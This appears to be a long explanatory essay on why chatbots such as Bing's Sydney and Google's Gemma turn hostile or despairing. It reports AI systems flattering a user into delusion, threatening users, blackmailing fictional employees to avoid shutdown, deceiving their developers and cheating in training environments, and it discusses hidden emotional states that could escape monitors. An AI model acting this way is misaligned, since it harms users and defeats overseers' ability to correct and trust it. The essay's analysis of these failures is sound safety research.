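Long conversations can also drift towards flattery. Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025) describes how Allan Brooks, encouraged by ChatGPT, came to believe over three weeks that he had discovered a mathematical formula on which the future of the world depended. Amanda Askell, who works on the behavior of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, said that in long conversations chatbots can have difficulty recognizing that the discussion has become absurd and correcting course. Sydney's hour of love declarations to Kevin Roose looks like the same kind of failure, since each new declaration fitted the romance already in the conversation.

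### Why Sydney differed from ChatGPT

ChatGPT had been public for more than two months when Microsoft launched the new Bing. Both ran on OpenAI models, but ChatGPT hardly ever threatened users, even though they had tricked it into breaking its rules many times. In February 2023, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, suggested that Sydney had never gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on people's ratings that had shaped ChatGPT. Willison shared the idea in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*.

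In Gwern's account, Microsoft licensed an advanced model from OpenAI, probably an early GPT-4, but did not get the human ratings data or the tools for training on it. ChatGPT's success then pressured Microsoft to launch before Google did. Training on human ratings is complicated and can go wrong in many ways, so Microsoft's engineers chose a quicker method. They fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on sample conversations. Gwern guessed that some of these came from Microsoft's older chatbots, which would explain the new chatbot's many emojis.

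A model trained only to imitate examples does well while the conversation resembles them. When a user moves the conversation away from those examples, the model makes a small mistake, which makes the conversation stranger and the next reply likely to be worse. Raters had penalized ChatGPT for replies like that, so it tended to return to its usual manner. Gwern also pointed out that Sydney repeated itself the way base models do. When Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible-AI engineering for the new model, described the safety work at the launch, she mentioned fine-tuning and automated testing but not training on human ratings.

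Web search may have made the outbursts worse. When someone asked Bing about Sydney, the chatbot could retrieve recent articles and posts about Sydney's outbursts and add them to the text it was continuing. In Marvin von Hagen's exchange, for example, it looked him up before calling him a threat. As coverage grew, there was more text for it to find about how Sydney was supposed to behave.

Microsoft confirmed part of this account in March, when it said that Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about releasing a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 without training it more, and had said that fixing inaccurate or bizarre replies would take time. Parakhin wrote on 1 March that Bing's new choice of tones involved "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models" (RLHF is training on human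 feedback). Gwern took all this as confirmation. Microsoft's statement does settle which model it used, and the newspaper's report supports the claim that Microsoft was in a hurry. The claim that Sydney had no training on human ratings is likely but less certain, because "more training" could mean several things and Parakhin was describing an update made after the outbursts.

### Repeated rejection and Google's Gemma

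If Gwern was right, Sydney's trouble was too little post-training. But post-training can also make outbursts more common, as it did in Gemma, a family of Google models anyone can download. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tried to measure the kind of self-loathing that users had reported from Gemini, Google's main line of models. They gave nine models a task and repeatedly told them that their answer was wrong.

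Some tasks were number puzzles with no solution. Others were factual questions such as the capital of France, matters of opinion such as the best programming language, and requests taken from real users. The conversations ran from three to eight turns. In most, the user's rejections were neutral, but in one set they were aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic. The researchers collected 4,000 responses from each model and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, score each response from 0 to 10 for expressed frustration. They counted scores of 5 or more as high.

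| Score | Example of a response at that level |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | "I apologize for repeatedly failing to find the correct solution." |
| 3–4 | "I give up and cannot find the right arrangement." |
| 5–6 | "Why is my brain struggling? It's horrible and terrible" |
| 7–8 | "Im giving in!!! Im giving up:(" |
| 9–10 | "IM BREAKING DOWN", followed by more than a hundred sad faces |

Averaged over the tests, about 35 percent of responses from Gemma's 27-billion-parameter version were high in frustration. In the eight-turn conversations the figure was over 70 percent, compared with less than 1 percent for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. The others were Claude, GPT, Grok, Qwen and OLMo models. Gemini also berated itself, though more coherently, calling its inability to solve a puzzle "frankly astounding". The most agitated response from Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a calm calculation with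 one word in capitals.

An AI judge assigned the scores, but when a second model, GPT-5-mini, rescored 260 responses, 78 percent of its scores were within one point of the first judge's. A bigger limitation is that the tests were designed to provoke distress, so the 35 percent figure doesn't show how often ordinary users would see it. The tests also measured despair much better than rage. When another AI freely probed each model for fear, depression, frustration and anger, Gemma had the highest scores for everything except anger.

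Gemma's average frustration score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. When the researchers replaced the rejections with a bare "Ok", frustration fell almost to zero, even on the impossible puzzles. Blanking out the model's own earlier answers also reduced it substantially. The spiral therefore depended on repeated rejection and on a record of Gemma's increasingly miserable replies, rather than on failure at the task alone. Both results fit the idea that a model continues whatever kind of document the conversation has become.

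To find out which stage of training was responsible, Soligo and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. Base models do not reliably answer questions, so the researchers took 20 of Gemma's frustrated responses, cut them off partway, had Claude paraphrase them to remove Gemma's style, and asked each model to continue them. The three base models behaved fairly similarly. On the puzzles, none had an average frustration score above 1.5. On the text questions, where the researchers cut the responses at the first emotional words, 14 percent of OLMo's continuations were highly frustrated, compared with 8 percent of Gemma's and 5 percent of Qwen's.

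Pretraining apparently gave all three model families the capacity to sound frustrated, which post-training then suppressed in Qwen and OLMo and amplified in Gemma. The researchers cut off a puzzle response after 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), before it contained any emotion, and had the models continue it. Base Gemma expressed high frustration in 2 percent of continuations and post-trained Gemma in 6 percent, while post-trained Qwen and OLMo never did. Google has not published enough about Gemma's training for outsiders to say what went wrong.

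A small amount of training nearly eliminated Gemma's highly frustrated responses. Prompts telling Gemma that it was naturally calm and that proving a puzzle impossible counted as a win still left 10.5 percent of responses highly frustrated. Training it to imitate 650 calm responses did not work either. The researchers then tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same question, making the preferred response more likely relative to the other. They used 280 pairs, each with one frustrated answer to a number puzzle and one calm answer. After a single pass through the pairs, the share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35 percent to 0.3 percent. The improvement carried over to questions unrelated to numbers, and Gemma did no worse on tests of mathematics, science and emotional understanding.

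The difference may arise because imitation only shows a model what to write, while a pair also shows it what to avoid. Sydney had probably learned mostly by imitation, if Gwern was right. But the comparison is rough, because the researchers also found that one version of the imitation training slightly increased the distress, which they examined in an appendix.

### Newer Gemma and Gemini models

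Google's next generation, Gemma 4, expresses much less frustration. Dhoot and Shah, in *Failing to Ragebait the New Gemma* (2026), ran the same kind of test and found that Gemma 4's frustration still rose with repeated rejections. It reached a level slightly above that of other companies' models but far below Gemma 3's. They then rewrote the first six turns of a conversation so that the model appeared to have been frustrated from the start. Gemma 3 continued in the same tone, while Gemma 4 returned to a calmer one almost at once, though its frustration score on the puzzles stayed somewhat above its baseline.

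Dhoot and Shah guessed that Gemma 3 kept to its assistant persona less reliably. Researchers can estimate how close a model is to that persona from its "assistant axis", a direction in its internal activity that separates its normal manner from other characters. By this measure, Gemma 4 stayed close to where it was in a neutral conversation about programming, while Gemma 3 moved further away. This supports the idea that outbursts happen when a model drifts from its usual persona, but Dhoot and Shah do not know how Google made the new model more stable.

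Many recent models write out their reasoning before they reply. Over a conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning and replies grew more frustrated together. Gemma 4's replies also grew more frustrated, but its reasoning stayed dry and analytical. The error bars were wide, so this could be noise. If the result holds up, Gemma 4 displayed an emotion that was absent from its reasoning.

Another experiment in 2026 tested 18 models, including newer Gemini models and models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model played an office assistant that needed four figures for a report due at five o'clock, and the user kept putting off sending them all day. At first, the models mostly stayed friendly. The experimenter then added an instruction to call the user Michael instead of Mike if the model was upset. With this instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote "I am incredibly upset with you right now" and begged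 for the data. Gemini 3.5 Flash asked for the database login in about 6.6 percent of its conversations, while the other models almost never did. OpenAI's newer models rarely called the user Michael. Nearly every model became pleasant again when the user cooperated.

The instruction was close to a request for a performance, and the experiment used only one office scenario. Still, the user's refusals were identical in both versions, and mentioning the possibility of being upset changed the models' tone far more than the day of bad treatment did. That is hard to reconcile with the idea of a chatbot that builds up resentment until it lashes out. Similarly, Roose had introduced the idea of a shadow self before Sydney described one.

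### A formula for when a conversation turns bad

In October 2026, several news outlets reported that physicists could predict when a chatbot would turn bad. Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* described a formula by Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo of George Washington University, just published in the journal Patterns. Their February preprint gives the details. In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo (2026) use "bad" to mean incorrect, irrelevant, harmful or garbled text, such as an answer that the Earth is flat. They did not study anger, but their formula describes how earlier conversation can push a model from one kind of output to another, and in principle someone could apply it to calm and hostile text.

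Language models represent each piece of text as a vector, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. A part of the model called attention compares the latest piece of text with everything before it and blends the earlier arrows, giving more weight to the better matches. Johnson and Huo compare the blend to a compass needle, and in their simplified model the next output is whichever option the needle matches best. They measure a match by the dot product, which is large when two arrows are long and point in similar directions.

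The formula gives *n*, the number of good outputs the model will produce before it switches:

*n* = Σ (P·B − P·D) × e^(P·B/T) ÷ [(B·D − B·B) × e^(B·B/T)]

- **P** is an item in the conversation so far, and Σ means adding up the results for all such items.
- **B** is the typical good output and **D** the typical bad one.
- **T** sets how strongly attention favors the best matches.

The top of the fraction is the head start that the conversation gives to good output, and the bottom is how much of that head start the model loses with each good output. The result, rounded up, is the number of good outputs before the model switches to bad output. If the head start is negative, the model produces bad output immediately.

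It may seem strange that good output should use up its own lead. This happens only when B·D is larger than B·B, meaning that the good arrow matches the bad one better than it matches itself, which is possible if the bad arrow is longer. Otherwise good output can reinforce itself and the switch may never come. Johnson and Huo illustrate the formula with short made-up arrows: (0.4, −0.3) for neutral text, (0.8, 0) for good output and (0.9, 0.5) for bad. With T set to 1, the results are:

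| Conversation so far | Head start | Lost per good output | Good outputs before the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neutral items | 0.303 | 0.152 | 2 |
| The same, plus two items at (0.2, 0.2), which lean towards bad output | 0.021 | 0.152 | 1 |
| The same, plus two items at (−0.2, −0.2), which lean away from it | 0.507 | 0.152 | 4 |

A few remarks on another subject can therefore hasten or delay the switch. After the switch, bad output can reinforce itself in the same way, which resembles Gemma's and Sydney's spirals.

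The evidence covers much less than the headlines suggest. Johnson and Huo tested six models with between 124 million and 410 million parameters, including GPT-2, from 2019. Gemma 27B is more than 60 times as large as the biggest of them. Their main comparison covered 18 combinations of model and prompt, and the formula was right in 16. But the model went wrong immediately in 13 of the 18, so always predicting an immediate failure would have been right that often. Both of the formula's errors involved negation. It treated "The Earth is not flat" as bad because the words are close to those of the false claim. The same weakness would be a problem in a monitor for hostile text, which could flag "I am not angry with you" because it contains the word "angry".

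The evidence for larger models is indirect. Johnson and Huo point to a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which 53 percent of 1,200 ChatGPT responses to risky prompts contained harmful material. They argue that the pattern of failures fits the formula, but they could not calculate *n* for ChatGPT because OpenAI does not publish the vectors. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026) extends the comparison to models of up to 12 billion parameters, using a theory that leaves out word order and treats each layer as having a single attention unit. Townsend (2026), in *Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Are at Risk of Turning Bad*, was more careful than most and described the formula as a tool for local models, small models that run on a phone or laptop without a company's filters. Johnson and Huo accept that post-training can push good and bad output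 far enough apart to prevent a switch on a given subject, but they think a new subject or a hostile prompt could bring the problem back.

### Whether models have emotions

Training and context can explain why a chatbot writes "I am scared", but they don't settle whether anything in the model should be called fear. Two psychologists, Amit Goldenberg of Harvard and James Gross of Stanford, took up that question after researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had "functional emotions". The Anthropic team did not claim that Claude feels anything. They had found 171 internal representations of emotion concepts, such as desperation and calm, and showed that strengthening or weakening some of them changed the model's behavior, including how often it misbehaved.

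In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) are also willing to set feeling aside, since they don't think a machine needs a body, a face or consciousness to have emotions. They ask whether its states do the two jobs that emotions do in people. One is to interpret a situation in light of what matters to the person, so the same event can frighten one person and excite another. The other is to reorganize how the person deals with it. When someone is afraid, attention narrows, decisions speed up and the body gets ready to act. These changes last for a while, then fade.

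Goldenberg and Gross find partial support on interpretation, since Claude's representations respond to the emotional significance of a conversation, somewhat as people do. But the Anthropic team found a consistent pattern for each emotion, while Goldenberg and Gross cite brain-imaging research in which the same emotion produces different patterns in different people and on different occasions. They suspect that Claude's patterns represent the concept of fear, much as Claude must represent the concept of France, and that this is different from being in a state of fear. This objection seems weaker than their other one, because they also say that an emotion need not take the same physical form in a machine as in a brain. If so, a machine's patterns could be more consistent than ours.

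Their stronger objection is that nothing in Claude gets reorganized. The model performs the same fixed sequence of calculations for every word, and an emotional representation affects the result just as any other feature of the text does. Evidence of lasting changes in attention, processing speed and the kinds of response the model makes would persuade them. Their example of emotion without a single body is a frightened crowd, whose collective attention narrows and whose decisions speed up.

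However, their paper is a commentary and reports no measurements. A language model runs a fixed sequence of calculations, but its attention weights change with every word, so a distressed passage could conceivably narrow what the model draws on for some time afterwards. Gemma's eight-turn spirals do at least persist, and they change the kind of response it gives. Soligo and colleagues say their results do not show whether the distress reflects a coherent internal state, deliberate role-play or statistical patterns learned from human writing.

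A representation of desperation that makes a model more likely to misbehave is a safety problem whether or not the model is desperate in any human sense. Such a model also doesn't quite fit the picture of an indifferent optimizer, whose choices depend only on its goal and its predictions. But the representation could drive the model's behavior without showing in anything the model writes.

### Curing the cause or hiding the expression

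Training on 280 pairs of answers to number puzzles nearly eliminated Gemma's distress, so the distress cannot have been essential to anything else the model did well. The training might have changed whatever produced the distress, or only taught Gemma to stop writing about it.

Soligo and colleagues found some evidence that the training changed the model's internal processing as well as its wording. If it had changed only the wording, adjusting the last layers, where the output words are selected, might have been enough. Adjusting layers from the 40th onwards (Gemma has 62) did not work, while adjusting only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as adjusting all of them. They also estimated how strongly emotional words registered in the middle layers, and the estimates were much lower for the retrained model, even when it was processing highly frustrated text.

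The retraining made Gemma much less likely to spiral into distress, but it did not teach the model to recover. When the researchers had the retrained model continue from near the end of an extremely distressed response, 38 percent of its continuations were still highly frustrated, about the same as for the base model. No model they tested recovered consistently.

They are also wary of using the same fix on more capable systems. Gemma's breakdowns were so incoherent that it probably could not have been strategically hiding anything. Larger models express distress more coherently and have begun to act on it. After many rejections, Gemini Flash wrote that it would no longer respond to messages saying "Wrong" or "Incorrect". If a company trained such a model to stop expressing anger, the model might keep an internal state that works like anger towards a user and act on it without warning. The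 risk would be greatest if the company also trained the emotion out of the model's written reasoning, where a monitor might have caught it. The researchers would prefer developers to prevent the instability in the original post-training and to keep checking whether what a model writes matches its internal state.

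## Did researchers worried about catastrophe see Sydney as an example of it?

Mostly they did not. In February and March 2023, several people who had been warning about an AI catastrophe for years published their opinions of Sydney, relying largely on screenshots and news reports. They generally thought the chatbot was harmless and probably wasn't pursuing any goal, and they were more disturbed that Microsoft had released it. They disagreed about whether Sydney should be called misaligned and how easily developers could fix failures like it.

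### Was Sydney after anything?

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on using their careers to do good, published one of the calmest assessments, *What Bing’s chatbot can tell us about AI risk*. The article accepted that Bing was doing things its designers did not want. But the catastrophe argument is about systems that have some coherent idea of a goal and make plans to reach it. Instrumental convergence gives only such systems a reason to seek power. The article argued that Bing probably had no such goals, because poor training was a better explanation for its behavior. Microsoft might have used too little human feedback, bad feedback, or an inferior training method. Bing seemed to have learned parts of what ChatGPT had learned, since it was often polite, had a more or less coherent personality, and ended even its most threatening messages with smiling emojis.

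In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, Holden Karnofsky (2023), a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, answered "yes and no" to whether the outbursts were the first signs of the risks he had written about. He had written about systems that develop their own goals because developers train them on ambitious tasks by trial and error. Karnofsky, who said he had no access to the chatbot, guessed that Bing was instead acting out a kind of story it had seen before, though he added that this could be dangerous too.

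Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, sounded much more alarmed. In his forum post *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023), he collected the most striking screenshots and expressed surprise at how badly Microsoft and OpenAI had fine-tuned the model. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that "misaligned" was probably the wrong word, in a comment reprinted by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi. Wentworth argued that the literal meaning of a model's output need not have anything to do with what the model is computing. A model can write that it is thinking about ways to kill someone without internally representing that person or any way of killing them. Most of Hubinger's examples struck him as a big dramatic show. A message that actually led to a death, or one that the model had worked out in order to cause a death, would be better evidence.

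Mowshowitz made the same distinction when he discussed a study that Hubinger had cited. The study found that larger models more often express a desire to gain resources or preserve their goals. Mowshowitz called expressing such a desire "very different from actually pursuing such goals". He expected a sufficiently capable AI to kill everyone by default, but he didn't think Sydney's threats were a sign of that.

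Other commenters on Hubinger's post thought Wentworth was too confident. One said that nobody had a principled way to tell a hallucination from goal-directed thinking. Another imagined a later model that could send requests over the internet and had just written that it was thinking about ways to kill someone. Its next output would continue that text, and a convincing enough performance of a murderer might include real requests to real computers. This is a good reply, because Wentworth's distinction is reassuring for a chatbot that can only write to a reader, but much less so for an agent, whose output includes commands that other software carries out. The point Karnofsky made in parentheses therefore deserved more discussion.

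One commenter proposed a way to test whether Sydney would try to hurt a user when it was angry. The user would tell the chatbot that a rare psychiatric condition made a certain film actor's name deadly to them, then bring up prompt injection, a subject that often made it angry, and see whether it used the name. Someone tried roughly this in about five conversations. In most of them the chatbot became annoyed or even angry and ended the conversation, but it never wrote the name. This is a very small sample, and the chatbot might not have realized that it could use the name to hurt the user. Still, the result is what one would expect if it was producing angry text without looking for a way to hurt anybody.

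Even some of the more alarmed writing had little to do with Sydney's temper. *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, another forum post from that February, argued in part that the chatbot wrote and reasoned much better than ChatGPT. It also suggested, correctly, that the chatbot was running on GPT-4.

### What "misaligned" meant

Hubinger explained in the discussion that he had chosen examples of the model doing what Microsoft and OpenAI presumably did not want. His critics used the word "misaligned" differently.

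| Test for misalignment | Who used it | Verdict on Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| The system does things its developers presumably did not want | Hubinger | Misaligned |
| The system aims at such things and makes plans to achieve them | 80,000 Hours | Probably not |
| The system's output does harm, or the system designed it to do harm | Wentworth | Mostly not |

These verdicts could all be correct. 80,000 Hours said outright that Bing passed Hubinger's test, and Hubinger did not claim in his post that Bing had a plan. But a reader who knows the word "misaligned" from the argument about paperclips may see it in a headline and assume that Bing had a plan.

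Commenters also criticized Hubinger's choice of examples. They said that if the test was whether Microsoft would object, most of the examples should have been dull ones, such as made-up sources, which were surely far more common than threats. The reply was that ChatGPT made up sources too, but it was very hard to get it to threaten anyone, so the hostility was the new and surprising part. One critic still thought Microsoft had more to fear from a falsehood that somebody believed, acted on and sued over.

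The hostile cases were the right ones to collect as evidence that Bing's training had gone wrong in a way that ChatGPT's had not, but they are a poor guide to how Bing usually failed. Bing was much more likely to give a wrong answer with a footnote than to make a threat.

### The trouble with "having goals"

The verdict from 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on AI risk, depends on whether Bing had goals. In a footnote to the article, the author admits to being unsure what it means to have goals, and therefore unsure whether Bing had any. The author adds that the vagueness of the idea is also a reason to doubt the whole argument from instrumental convergence, which starts from a system that has a goal.

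How damaging the concession is depends on how one defines having a goal. On a loose definition, a system has a goal if its behavior keeps tending towards some result. Sydney arguably had one for an hour, since it kept returning to Kevin Roose's marriage whatever he said. But a thermostat also has a goal in this sense, so having one is not enough reason to expect a system to seek power.

A stricter definition requires the system to represent some outcome, compare actions by how likely they are to bring it about, and try another approach when one fails. Instrumental convergence is far more plausible for such a system. Sydney probably doesn't meet this definition. It stopped talking about love to give sensible advice about rakes, and it couldn't remember earlier conversations, so it had little means of pursuing anything from one day to the next. Its persistence within a single conversation is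 only weak evidence that it met the definition, because a text predictor continuing a love story would have been just as persistent.

A defender of the catastrophe argument can therefore avoid the vagueness by adopting the stricter definition, which is all that the off-switch calculation, for example, requires. But the defender then has to show that training will produce systems with goals in this sense, a claim about real AI that evidence could support or undermine. It would be cheating to use the loose definition to establish that AIs have goals and then the strict one to conclude that they will seek power. The footnote is right that people who talk about "goals" without saying which kind they mean have not yet made the argument.

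People might also lose control of an AI that has no goals in either sense, and Mowshowitz sketched one way this could happen. Suppose that a chatbot much like Sydney becomes the main way people search for information, and that it has learned from its training text to be nice to those who are nice to it. Websites that praise it get more visitors. People notice, so companies start to flatter it in public and critics grow nervous. When users ask the chatbot about its future, it predicts what a character in its position would say, which is that it should have more computing power and that there should be rules against modifying it or shutting it down. Its admirers push for both. Before long, people have effectively handed it control of the future, even though all it ever did was predict text.

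Mowshowitz gave this story very little probability and called it a distraction from the real risk. It requires many people to behave foolishly for a long time, though he remarked that humans had done this kind of thing before without any AI. The story is useful as a counterexample to 80,000 Hours' claim that misalignment leads to the kind of catastrophe it feared only if the system has a goal. That claim may be true of a sudden seizure of power by an AI, but it is not obviously true of every way people could lose control.

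### Would a fix last?

Researchers also disagreed about the future, and some of their predictions can now be checked. Karnofsky expected Bing to behave less weirdly over time because he thought changing an AI's behavior was straightforward. Hubinger was less sure. He raised the "scary hypothesis" that Bing used a larger model than ChatGPT, and that "more agentic failures" like Bing's are harder to remove from larger models.

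Gary Marcus, whose complaints about chatbots had little to do with human extinction, had a different worry. He set it out in a column that Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, republished. Arvind Narayanan had listed four possible explanations for Bing's behavior:

- Bing was a new model with no guardrails.
- Its filter had been too annoying to use in a search engine.
- Microsoft had turned the filter off to get more feedback.
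- Microsoft had trusted written instructions to do the filter's job.

Marcus added a fifth, that Microsoft had applied human-feedback training developed for an older model to a newer one, where it did not work. Reinforcement learning is notoriously finicky. A system from the AI company DeepMind set records on Atari games, but failed at Breakout when the paddle was moved up a few pixels. If safety training is equally brittle, developers might have to redo it for every update, and they would find out whether it had worked only by trying it on the public. Marcus contrasted this with new drugs, which are tested before they are sold.

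Karnofsky's prediction was right about Bing, though at first Microsoft mostly cut conversations short and did not need to change the model. The prediction has also been fairly accurate since then. For example, Gemma's despair was easy to train away, although chatbots from several companies still have occasional outbursts.

Hubinger's scary hypothesis has held up less well. OpenAI put its own version of GPT-4 into ChatGPT in March 2023, after much more post-training than Sydney had probably received, and it did not become known for threatening people. So the size of the model was not the main problem. Later models were more capable still, and in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025, Hubinger (2025) considered most of them "pretty well aligned". He also lowered his estimate of the chance that scaling up pretraining would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment,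 from 5–10 percent at the beginning of 2024 to 1–5 percent. That is a slightly different question from the one he raised about Sydney, which was whether failures would resist removal. He also recalled that he and his co-authors had argued in early 2023 that a model trained only to predict text would probably remain a predictor, so the scary hypothesis was never a firm forecast.

Hubinger was still very worried. His reason resembles Karnofsky's warning that making Bing less weird "might even provide false reassurance". The misaligned personas that researchers had seen by 2025 were easy to catch, because they wrote out their bad reasoning and misbehaved openly. Hubinger thought the more melodramatic cases, such as models resorting to blackmail in tests, came from something like fictional AI characters. This is close to Karnofsky's guess that Sydney was acting out a story.

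He does not expect that to continue. A weak model would imitate a superintelligence badly, so training is unlikely to favor that imitation over a character from a film. As models become more capable, the imitation gets better at the tasks developers reward. Training may then select for a persona based on the model's own idea of how a superintelligence would behave, and a misaligned persona of that kind could be much better at hiding. If he is right, outbursts like Sydney's will become rarer as the danger grows. They would also become rarer if developers were getting better at aligning models, so we could not tell from their absence which had happened.

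Mowshowitz had feared something similar for a more cynical reason. He thought the bad publicity might lead companies to adopt precautions that would keep later warning signs from appearing in public, while employees whose jobs depended on being fooled convinced themselves that all was well. The retraining of Gemma gives some grounds for hope, but the researchers who did it had the same fear about more capable models.

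Marcus was probably wrong about the mechanism. He thought Microsoft had reused human-feedback training on a model it did not suit, but later evidence suggests that Microsoft skipped that training. His conclusion that good behavior in one model does not guarantee good behavior in the next did not depend on the mechanism. The differences in behavior between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 support that conclusion, even for models from the same company.

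### Haste and ignorance at Microsoft

The reassured, the alarmed and the skeptical largely agreed that Sydney was better evidence about the people who had made it than about what a machine might want. For Karnofsky this was the "yes" in "yes and no". He argued that companies were racing to build ever larger "digital brains" with very little idea of what went on inside them, and that when one turned out hostile, outsiders could only guess why. He summed up the developer's position as "You just don't know what you just made." Mowshowitz thought the core of the story was a rush to "get this out the door first", and quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying he was most excited about starting a new race. Marcus wanted Congress to find out what had happened.

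80,000 Hours also took Bing as evidence that competition might lead companies to release AI before it was ready. But it compared the launch to that of *Assassin's Creed Unity*, a buggy 2014 video game. A buggy game doesn't show that its publisher would be equally careless with something lethal. The author's best guess was that companies have more incentive to be careful as their systems become more dangerous, so Bing revealed little about how they would handle a very dangerous one.

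The incentives against releasing untested AI were not very strong at the time. Mowshowitz hoped that investors would punish companies for doing it, and noted that Microsoft's share price fell from a high of $272 on 14 February to $258 three days later. The share price was still up 11 percent for the month.

Reports that the chatbot had misbehaved during an earlier test in India soon made the launch look worse. Marcus had drawn attention to complaints on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum, and Futurism reported that some dated from late November 2022, more than two months before the Western launch. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the chatbot's disturbing behavior months before Roose did. In one exchange from that November, a user wanted to report the chatbot's misbehavior to its creator, and it replied that this was "a futile attempt" and that the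 user was "either desperate or delusional". Semafor criticized Microsoft for not initially disclosing the Indian test, or what it might have learned there, even though transparency was one of the company's principles for responsible AI.

Mikhail Parakhin, the manager on the Bing project, wrote at the time that Sydney had been running for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". The forum posts seem to contradict this, unless nobody on his team had read them. He also said that the chatbot had gone through several versions, beginning with an older Microsoft model, so the users who complained in November may not have been talking to GPT-4.

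In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. The investigation found, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without telling them. OpenAI had advised against the test, and the two companies' joint safety board had not cleared it. Mowshowitz returned to the story that year, and his *OpenAI #16* cited a confirmation that the test had gone ahead without the board's approval.

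Microsoft had described the same board in a 2023 policy statement, saying that the companies set up the board's processes in 2021, expecting to need "a comprehensive pre-release review process", and had used them on several models including GPT-4. Both accounts can be true if the board reviewed GPT-4 after people in India had already been using it but before the release that Americans and Europeans heard about.

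Karnofsky was right that nobody could explain why the chatbot was hostile. But Microsoft could have paid more attention to complaints from the Indian test without understanding neural networks any better. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, told Roose that such behavior was impossible to discover in the laboratory, but by then users in that test had already discovered some of it and written in to complain.

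It also counts somewhat against the guess that companies will be more careful with more dangerous systems. It doesn't refute the guess, since nobody at Microsoft had reason to think that a search chatbot could kill people. But a company can only match its care to the danger if it knows how dangerous a new model is, and according to Microsoft's own statement, the board's reviews were meant partly to find out what a model could do. 80,000 Hours had worried most that a company would create a dangerous system without realizing it, though it thought this unlikely. This becomes more likely if a company lets people use a new model before its own safety board has reviewed it.

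## Do today's AI systems behave like single-minded optimizers?

The catastrophe argument requires systems that have goals in the strict sense, meaning that they plan towards an outcome. Researchers can now study whether AI companies are building such systems, using models far more capable than Sydney. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that current models do not fit this description very well. He thought they might cause a catastrophe anyway, possibly because of their personalities.

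### Amodei's case for personalities

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei rejects a version of instrumental convergence, the argument that a model trained on many kinds of tasks will learn to seek power in general and will eventually seek it at humanity's expense. He thinks that people who find this conclusive have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for a proof. He says they assume that a model must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and must work out all its methods from that goal.

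According to Amodei, Anthropic's researchers have found that AI models are more complicated than single-minded optimizers. Pretraining gives a model a wide range of humanlike motivations, or personas, and post-training mostly selects among them instead of installing a new goal. Post-training can also teach the model how to carry out a task, so it doesn't necessarily end up seeking power as the most effective way to complete it.

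He does not find this especially comforting. A model that has read many stories about AI rebellions might come to expect that it will rebel. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and conclude that humans deserve extermination for what they do to animals. It might decide that it is in a video game and must defeat all the other players to win. Training might also produce a personality that we would call psychotic, paranoid or violent in a human. None of these is quite power-seeking, but a very capable system in any of these states could kill everyone. Even the desire for power might be a character trait, since some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than any goal they would pursue as one.

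The essay partly revives TIME's 2023 worry that an unstable chatbot would become dangerous as it became more capable. This time, the person raising it runs a leading AI company and can cite experiments.

Amodei describes three experiments. In the first, researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and Claude then deceived and undermined the company's employees. In the second, they told Claude that it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch. Other companies' models often did the same. In the third, they told Claude not to cheat but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. It cheated, and then began to misbehave in other ways. According to Amodei, Claude had concluded that it was a "bad person". Anthropic solved the problem by changing the instructions so that cheating no longer implied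 a bad character. It told Claude to cheat whenever it could, and said that this would help the company understand its training environments.

Critics say such experiments practically force a model to misbehave. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used real production environments. This is a good defense of the cheating experiment, but the blackmail scenario remains artificial, and the model might have treated it as a story.

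### Did he attack a straw man?

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz called Amodei's passage about monomaniacal goals "a clear strawmanning." He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that the paperclip story involves one goal only because one is easier to explain, and that a superintelligence that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would behave the same way. Mowshowitz also quoted Harlan Stewart, who objected that Amodei never said whose argument he was criticizing. Stewart thought Amodei's essay followed a familiar industry strategy of dismissing critics as too theoretical and demanding definitive proof of disaster before changing course.

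One commenter on Mowshowitz's reply thought the accusation was unfair, arguing that a superintelligence could have many goals and still behave single-mindedly. If it wants a hundred things, and the value it places on more of each levels off at a different rate, then once it has plenty of most of them it will devote nearly all its resources to whichever levels off last. On this view, Amodei described his opponents' position correctly but was wrong to call it a hidden assumption, because they had argued for it openly.

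Yudkowsky is right that the number of goals makes little difference by itself, but it matters whether human survival is one of them, even if it has little weight. Models that inherit many humanlike motivations are more likely than a paperclip maximizer to give human survival some weight, although they might also inherit cruelty.

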